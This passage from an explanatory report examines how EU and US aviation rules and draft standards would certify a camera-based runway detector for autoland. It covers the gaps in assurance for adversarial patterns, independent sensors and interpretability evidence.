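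Dividing each of the six quantities in an aircraft's pose into ten intervals gives a million cells. LARD 2.0's roughly 110,000 images could fill at most 11% of them. Adding ten intervals each for the sun's height and direction would raise the total to 100 million, of which the images could fill about 0.1%. Larger cells are easier to fill, but the views within each one vary more. Even full coverage would provide little evidence of how a system would handle an attack, because someone can put a pattern beside the runway without changing any of these quantities.

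The EU's AI Act is more explicit about attackers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address. That duty does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account.

EASA responded in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. It covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, expected in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. Until EASA adopts these specifications, the Act's wording on adversarial examples is a good indication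 of what the runway detector's manufacturer will have to meet, but it places no direct obligation on the manufacturer.

### The United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan with no legal force. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. A runway detector would normally be learned AI. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for such systems because they specify the required result but not how to achieve it.

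In its roadmap, the FAA calls its guidance on software methods "not adequate" for learned AI. Engineers normally trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but they can't trace a single network weight back to a requirement such as finding a runway corner. The FAA also warns that engineers may be unable to identify all the ways a network could misbehave, and suggests extensive stress testing.

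The FAA wants to gain experience first with lower-risk uses, such as experimental aircraft and small drones. It uses issue papers to set out what each project has to show. In its *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), the agency tells applicants to contact it about any AI or machine learning in a design, and separately about any automatic landing system. A camera-guided autoland system would fall under both headings.

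Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early. On 28 September 2026, the agency had no draft aircraft certification policy open for comment.

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different. Our manufacturer might therefore have to present much of the same evidence in two forms.

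### A joint standard that stops at level C

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). They had hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The first edition of the new standard covers networks trained on labelled examples before use, which describes most runway detectors. Aviation has five assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. The standard goes no higher than C, but a detector that could steer an airliner off the runway in poor visibility would normally belong at A.

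Existing aviation guidelines may offer a way around this, because they sometimes allow a lower level for one of two independent systems if both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. The network could then be level C, with a conventional level A system checking it. The residual test would not qualify as the second system, because it depends on corners that the network supplies. An ILS receiver would be a better check, but only at runways with ILS.

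The draft leaves out information security, which is the subject of a separate report that is also unfinished and has the same target date. In their presentation, SAE and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Like conformal prediction, this approach works only while the images in service resemble the test images.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
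|---|---|---|
| Existing EU and US system safety rules | Binding | All aircraft systems, with or without AI |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Guidance; can bind a project through special conditions | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, 2026 version | Draft | Adds Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Levels 1 and 2 |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Mainly learned AI; does not use EASA's levels |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Learned AI up to assurance level C |

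### Why one in a billion does not describe an attack

For airliners, the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't demonstrate this by flying, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* puts commercial traffic at roughly 40 million flights a year. If each flight lasts two hours, the world's airliners together would take more than 37 years to fly that many hours.

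Manufacturers combine the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a landing camera and an ILS receiver each give a wrong position once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which comfortably meets the safety target.

As with the runway corners, multiplying the two sensors' failure rates is valid only if the sensors fail independently, and an attacker would make both fail in the same minute, with errors in the same direction.

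A single rare failure can cause the same problem. Suppose a particular arrangement of shadows and markings makes the detector report a position 25 m to one side, and an aircraft encounters it by chance once in a billion flight hours. That rate could be acceptable in a safety assessment, but it only measures how often the arrangement occurs by accident. Someone who discovers the arrangement can paint it beside a busy runway, and if 20 aircraft with the detector land there every hour, all 20 will encounter it.

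In a security assessment, the applicant lists the ways an attacker could get into a system, takes the severity of each outcome from the safety assessment, and judges how difficult the attack would be. This judgement is based on the access, knowledge, equipment and time the attacker would need, rather than a failure rate. Worse outcomes require stronger protection, which testers then try to defeat. The judgement can also go out of date even if the aircraft doesn't change, for example when someone publishes a similar runway detector, which makes an attack easier.

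EUROCAE says its airworthiness security process addresses "Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interaction". The term covers malware and forged data, but its usual definition excludes physical attacks and jamming. The cybersecurity item on the FAA's small-airplane list similarly focuses on new connections to aircraft networks, such as wireless links, maintenance computers and USB ports.

A painted pattern does not fit this process well. It reaches the network through the camera lens, which is meant to admit light, so it involves no unauthorised access. A safety assessment could treat the pattern as an unusual runway marking and give it a tiny probability, while a security assessment could exclude it as a physical attack. The applicant and the authority can close this gap by agreeing to include such patterns, but only if they think of it. However, EASA's suggested questions for regulators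 include how an applicant will detect and manage cyber threats and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service.

### Showing which features a network relies on

A detector can pass its tests by locating runways partly from cues that would not help over a real airport, such as the colours of a particular satellite map. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford looked for this problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, and proposed using the result as evidence for approval.

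Their network represents each of the 256 patches in a cropped image with 384 numbers. Individually, the numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers therefore used dictionary learning, a method that finds recurring patterns in such data, to write each patch's numbers, *z*, as

*z* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂

Each *d* is one of 512 patterns, and each *x* is the amount of that pattern in the patch. At most eight amounts can be nonzero, so a short list of patterns describes each patch.

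The training images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. If a pattern appeared about equally often in all four, the researchers classed it as "content", reasoning that all four sources show runways. If it appeared mostly in one or two, they classed it as "style". The examples they inspected supported this division, with content patterns responding to runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon, and style patterns to things like rendering faults.

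They then estimated how much each pattern contributes to the predicted corners by multiplying its average strength by its weight in the network's last layer. Content patterns accounted for 82% of the total.

This is useful evidence against one kind of shortcut, but the 82% figure is hard to interpret. The researchers set the threshold at the median, so half of the patterns count as content regardless of what the network has learned. Frequent patterns add more to the score and may also tend to vary less between sources, so some of the 82% could come from the method itself. A high score also does not show that a network is accurate. A second network, trained without the first one's general-purpose pretraining, scored 80% even though its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

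Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that anything all four sources share, such as clear skies, would count as content. They have not yet tested how removing individual patterns affects the predictions.

The same patterns can serve as a check in flight. A simple classifier checked for 34 of the 512 patterns to estimate whether the network had detected enough runway features to support an answer. Given one image with a runway and one missing all four runway corners, it ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. These cases were easy because all the corners were missing, and none of the images came from an attacker.

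Relying on runway features only partly protects the network against an attacker. It should make the network less sensitive to irrelevant colours and textures, but a painted false threshold has the features the network has learned to use, and the in-flight check might accept the image because of them.

Whether EASA would accept this evidence for the researchers' purpose is also uncertain. They point out that EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a system's inputs, outputs and "situation representation", which they take to mean the network's internal values. The relevant objectives are in the human-factors part of the guidance, which is largely about people and AI working as a team, so EASA may have meant something closer to a picture of the flight that people and the AI share.

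### The evidence for a runway detector

The manufacturer could combine this analysis with tests, proofs and checks in flight.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Training records and domain coverage | The data include the planned distances, angles and lighting | Safety when someone alters a scene within those limits |
| Tests on unseen runways | Typical accuracy | Very rare failures and chosen inputs |
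| Searches for the worst input | The detector withstands the attacks tried | Resistance to other attacks |
| Closed-loop simulation and flight tests | The aircraft recovers from the errors tested | Recovery from a sequence nobody tried |
| Mathematical proofs | No change within a defined set exceeds a limit | Safety outside that set or on other images |
| Monitors in flight | The system rejects many inconsistent or damaged images | Detection of a consistent false runway |
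| Interpretability | The network relies mainly on runway features | That those features are genuine |
| Independent sensors | An attack on one sensor causes a disagreement | Safety against a joint attack, or when a sensor is unavailable |
| Security assessment | The known ways in have suitable protection | Safety against routes the assessment missed or excluded |

The easiest way to strengthen the application would be to give the detector a smaller role. EASA says the amount of assurance should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A detector that only warns the crew when its output differs from the ILS would need much less evidence than one that steers the aircraft. However, a detector limited to these warnings would be of no use at an airport without ILS.

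Approval also slows changes to the detector. The FAA expects every retrained version to go through safety assurance before use. If someone published a working attack, the manufacturer could retrain the network quickly but would have to show that the new version was safe, including in conditions the old one handled well. In the meantime, airlines might have to stop using camera guidance, or restrict it to runways where another system can check it.
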